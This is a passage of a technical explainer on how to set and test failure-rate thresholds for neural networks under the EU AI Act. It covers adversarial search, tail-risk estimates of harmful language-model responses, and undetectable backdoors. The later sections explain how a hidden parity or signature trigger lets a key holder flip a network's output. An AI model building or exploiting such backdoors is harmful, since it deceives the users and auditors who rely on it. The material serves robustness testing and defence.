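Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the part most relevant to the threshold question. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025, marked as not yet an international standard, and has since registered a final draft for formal approval. The stated scope is how to select, apply and manage statistical methods, and it doesn't mention a permitted failure share. Anyone using Part 3 to pass or fail a network will probably have to find θ and the two error rates elsewhere.

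### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but sets no numerical threshold. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

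The Commission's Joint Research Centre said these duties would start in August 2026. An amending law has since postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft harmonised standards on subjects that include accuracy and robustness. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, an annex will match the standard's clauses to the corresponding legal requirements.

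CEN and CENELEC announced special measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a quality management standard as published and the trustworthiness series, which includes accuracy and robustness, as still under development. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives January 2027 as the date of the next draft on accuracy and robustness, so this part will probably miss the target.

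The finished standards may not set a limit on the proportion of failures either. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft on accuracy as offering terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in every sector. A single limit is unlikely to suit both a recruitment tool and a braking system, so each provider will probably have to choose and justify its own. A customer or regulator can test a provider's claim that its network is "99.9 percent robust" only if the provider also states the region, the distribution and the definition of a failure.

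## Does a small proportion protect against someone searching for failures?

A small proportion of failing inputs protects well against random disturbances but poorly against an attacker. A network that fails on one input in a million is unlikely to fail in a few thousand uses if the inputs are random. But an attacker searches for failing inputs and needs to find only one.

In a large region, even a tiny proportion of failures is an enormous number. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If each value can move by up to 8 steps in either direction on the scale from 0 to 255, it has 17 possible settings. The region then contains 17^3072, or about 2^12,557, images (ignoring values too close to 0 or 255 to move the full distance). One in a million is about 2^(−20), so a network that fails on one in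 a million of these images still has about 2^12,537 adversarial examples.

### Why searching beats random draws

Even if there are many failures, they are hard to find by chance when they make up only one in a million inputs. Attackers find them by using the network's gradient, which shows how each input value affects the score of the correct label. If they move every value slightly in the direction that lowers this score, the effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

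Suppose a very simple classifier's score falls by one point for each step a value moves in its harmful direction and rises by one point for each step the other way. The label becomes wrong once the net loss reaches a cut-off. For a random image in the region, each value adds 24 to the variance of the net loss, so the standard deviation is √(3,072 × 24), or about 272 points.

| Cut-off | Failing share for random images | What an attacker has to change |
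|---|---|---|
| 632 points | 1 percent | 632 values by one step |
| 1,291 points | one in a million | 1,291 values by one step |
| 3,072 points | less than one in 10^29 | every value by one step |

Reducing the failing share ten-thousandfold only doubles the number of steps the attacker needs. Even in the last row, where no random test would find a failure, the attacker uses an eighth of the permitted change.

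Real networks are not this simple, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that several image classifiers behave similarly. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value. If a linear classifier fails on a share μ of the noisy images, its nearest failure is at a distance of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

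where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1 percent and σ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, d is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, 24 times as far.

Ford and colleagues then searched for failures with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step in the most harmful direction while keeping it in the region. For most test images, the nearest failure they found was at about the distance the formula predicts. In one example, an ImageNet classifier labelled one in every thousand noisy versions of a panda image "miniature poodle". The noisy versions were typically 31.4 from the original, but the attack produced the same wrong label at a distance of 0.189. The formula was least accurate for a network trained on adversarial examples, whose failures were further away than predicted.

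Even an attacker who cannot compute gradients can draw images at random. At 3,000 images a second, this takes less than six minutes on average to find a one-in-a-million failure. A tester needs about 3/θ draws without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the share of failures is below θ. If the share equals θ, an attacker needs 1/θ draws on average to find one. Random testing therefore cannot prove that failures are too rare for an equally well-equipped attacker to find.

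### Measurements on trained networks

At radii under 12.75 steps, ResNet18 passed the test that fewer than 1 percent of perturbations cause failures for more than 90 percent of images. But Huang and colleagues cite two earlier papers as evidence that attacks on popular CIFAR-10 networks succeed around almost every image at a radius of 8 steps. Random perturbations thus seem to cause few failures even at radii where an attacker nearly always succeeds.

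The error in the sample-size formula makes "below 2 percent" a safer reading than "below 1 percent". Huang and colleagues report no attack on their own ResNet18, so the two figures may come from differently trained networks.

One comparison of two methods used a smaller network, with four layers and 7,154 neurons. The verifier ERAN could usually rule out all failures only at radii below 2. At a radius of 18.49, 70 percent of regions still passed the test for a proportion of failures below 0.1 percent. Part of this difference arises because ERAN is conservative and may fail to prove that a safe region is safe.

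A region can even pass when the network mislabels the image at its centre, which is the image a user is most likely to submit. Of the CIFAR-10 test images that the network RegNetX got wrong, 4.18 percent had a reported failing share below 1 percent at a radius of 52.86.

### The case for measuring a proportion

Most disturbances to a camera's images are accidental. A raindrop or a change of light can move an image well outside the radius within which a verifier can rule out failures. Huang and colleagues argue that proofs of perfect safety are then no use for judging the network's reliability. They also doubt that anyone can eliminate every failure, because a network trained on examples only approximates the right answer on other inputs.

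Trying to eliminate every failure also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, which eases this trade-off and takes less computation than training against attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level.

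The geometry of large regions supports their case. Suppose a verifier proves that a CIFAR-10 network never fails when each of an image's 3,072 values moves by at most 7 steps. If random noise can move each value by up to 8 steps, the proof covers only (15/17)^3072 of the possible images, or about 2^(−555).

But the same calculation weakens the case for using the proportion as a measure of security. A network could mislabel every image within a radius of 7, apart from the reference image, and still fail on only 2^(−555) of the images within a radius of 8. The mislabelled images would be the least visibly altered ones, so an attacker would probably prefer them. Testing at smaller radii as well would expose this network, but not one whose failures are rare at every radius.

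Training experiments also show that robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks can differ. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 networks on seven datasets, using four common attacks and several kinds of random noise. Training against attacks usually improved resistance to both. Training for random noise preserved more accuracy on unaltered images but protected less against attacks. Someone who needs security therefore cannot rely on a method that only reduces the proportion of failures under random noise.

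### What an average conceals

An attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one that is easy to attack, so an average over many images can be misleading. The usual summary is *robust accuracy*, the percentage of images that keep the right label under every perturbation up to a fixed size. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, 2025) instead estimate each image's critical radius, the largest perturbation size at which the network provably never fails, and study how these radii are distributed.

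For 11 of 12 conventionally trained networks that classify handwritten digits, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In the hypothetical example below, two networks with log-normal radii both have a robust accuracy of 90 percent at 10 steps, but the logarithm of the radius has a standard deviation of 0.25 for network A and 1 for network B.

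| Largest change an attacker can make | Images vulnerable in A | Images vulnerable in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | less than 0.01% | 2.4% |
| 10 steps | 10% | 10% |
| 20 steps | 93% | 28% |

Network A is safer against small attacks and network B is safer against large ones, but both have the same score at 10 steps. An average failing share can similarly hide vulnerable images.

Bosman and colleagues found that an image's critical radii on different networks were usually strongly correlated, but some images that were easy to attack on one network needed a much larger change on another. A tester therefore cannot rely on a list of vulnerable images compiled for an earlier network. Measuring the whole distribution takes a lot of computation, and exact verification was too slow to give precise results for some networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs or traffic signs. The radii for most of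 the networks trained to resist attacks also did not follow the log-normal pattern, so a few measured radii may not be enough to infer the rest.

### Many uses

Rare failures can matter without an attacker if people use a system often enough. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t uses is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

For p = one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1 percent after 1,000 independent uses, 9.5 percent after 100,000, 63 percent after a million and 95 percent after three million. Keeping this chance below 1 percent over a billion uses requires p below about one in 100 billion. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would require about 300 billion random draws without a failure, which would take about three years at 3,000 draws a second.

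Developers of language models face this problem because people send the models billions of queries a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. That makes one harmful response a day on average. A footnote in the paper gives the chance of at least one harmful response a day as approximately 1, but the correct figure is 63 percent.

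A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe response thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random, it responded harmfully to 74 percent of the requests at least once in 10,000 tries.

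An automated judge decided which responses were harmful. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of the requests even if every response were safe. But the judge flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably do not explain most of the result for Llama.

Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples by altering the model to produce harmful responses more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a response, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful response to a query by several orders of magnitude.

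Some queries are more likely to fail than others. If query i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n). For a given average probability, this chance is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, so an estimate based only on the average can be too low. For example, a million queries with an average failure probability of one in two million have a 39 percent chance of at least one failure if the risk is spread evenly, but a 50 percent chance if a single query carries all of it.

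Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate the risk of the worst queries from a small test. They found that the logarithm of the highest failure probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of e^(−12), or about six in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has e^(−9), or about one in 8,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then e^(−6.75), or about one in 850, for 10,000 queries, and e^(−5.06), or about one in 160, for 100,000.

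Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The largest extrapolation they tested was a thousandfold, but going from a typical test to billions of queries requires a much larger one. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but an attacker may change tactics after each refusal.

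### Failures that the developer hides

A developer can also plant failures that random testing will miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the network's answer by slightly altering any input.

Their simplest version divides the input values into n groups and assigns a secret bit to each. An added circuit computes one parity per group and takes over the output if every parity matches its secret bit. On a CIFAR-10 image, the circuit could check whether each group's colour values add up to an odd or even number. With 100 groups, only about one image in 10^30 would match by chance. Someone who knew the secret bits could make any image match by changing at most 100 values by one step each, and could use one more value to choose the label.

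Anyone who inspected this network's weights could find the circuit and copy the key. A stronger version uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The network treats part of the input as a message and part as its signature, and a valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the secret key, an efficient algorithm would have to break the signature scheme to find even one input on which the altered network's output differs from the original's.

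This gives a practical example of a network that is hard to verify. If the original network has no failures in the region, every failure of the altered one contains a valid signature. A fast program for deciding whether a failure exists would let the bit-by-bit search described earlier find one, and so forge a signature.

An inspector might still notice that the network contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two more constructions for particular networks with one hidden layer, in which the developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in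 one of these constructions an attacker without the key can find even stronger adversarial examples, so the key gives the developer little advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that no test can detect much better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power, because the altered and honest networks have almost the same probability distribution. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor causes a different kind of failure, in which two different inputs get almost the same output, and would not necessarily make a slightly altered stop sign get the wrong label.

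Random testing still detects backdoors that affect a large enough share of inputs. Drawing random inputs is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must affect a vanishingly small share of them, as Goldwasser and colleagues note. A cruder backdoor might make the network fail whenever certain colour values take exact settings within the 8-step region. The table applies the earlier example rule, which allows 32 failures in 48,000 draws, to a network whose only failures come from this cruder backdoor.

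| Values the trigger fixes | Share of the region | Average failures in 48,000 draws | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 17 | 2,824 | fails |
| 2 | 1 in 289 | 166 | fails |
| 3 | 1 in 4,913 | 10 | passes with some failures |
| 4 | 1 in 83,521 | 0.6 | passes, often with no failures |
| 10 | 1 in 2 trillion | almost none | passes with no failures |

With three fixed values, the tester sees the failures, but the network still passes under the rule. The tester should keep those images anyway, because examining them might reveal what they have in common. A trigger that needs a change of more than 8 steps, such as a bright sticker, lies outside the region, so it never appears in the test.

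### Averaging over random noise

A small proportion of failures can protect against an attacker if the system runs the network on many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar averaging method as a defence against backdoors. Slightly changing the input hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so a trigger that depends on exact values no longer controls the result.

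Suppose the noise is normally distributed with σ = 0.1, and the network fails on 1 percent of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker has to move the image far enough for at least half of the copies to fail. The worst case is a flat boundary between safe and failing images, as in a linear classifier, where the attacker must move the image by at least 0.23. This bound holds however a network's failures are arranged, apart from the small chance that the sampled copies are unrepresentative.

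The guaranteed distance is short, equivalent to changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about one step. Reducing the failing share to one in a million increases the distance only to 0.48. More noise can extend the protection, but it makes the network less accurate. A developer who knows how much noise the system adds can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.
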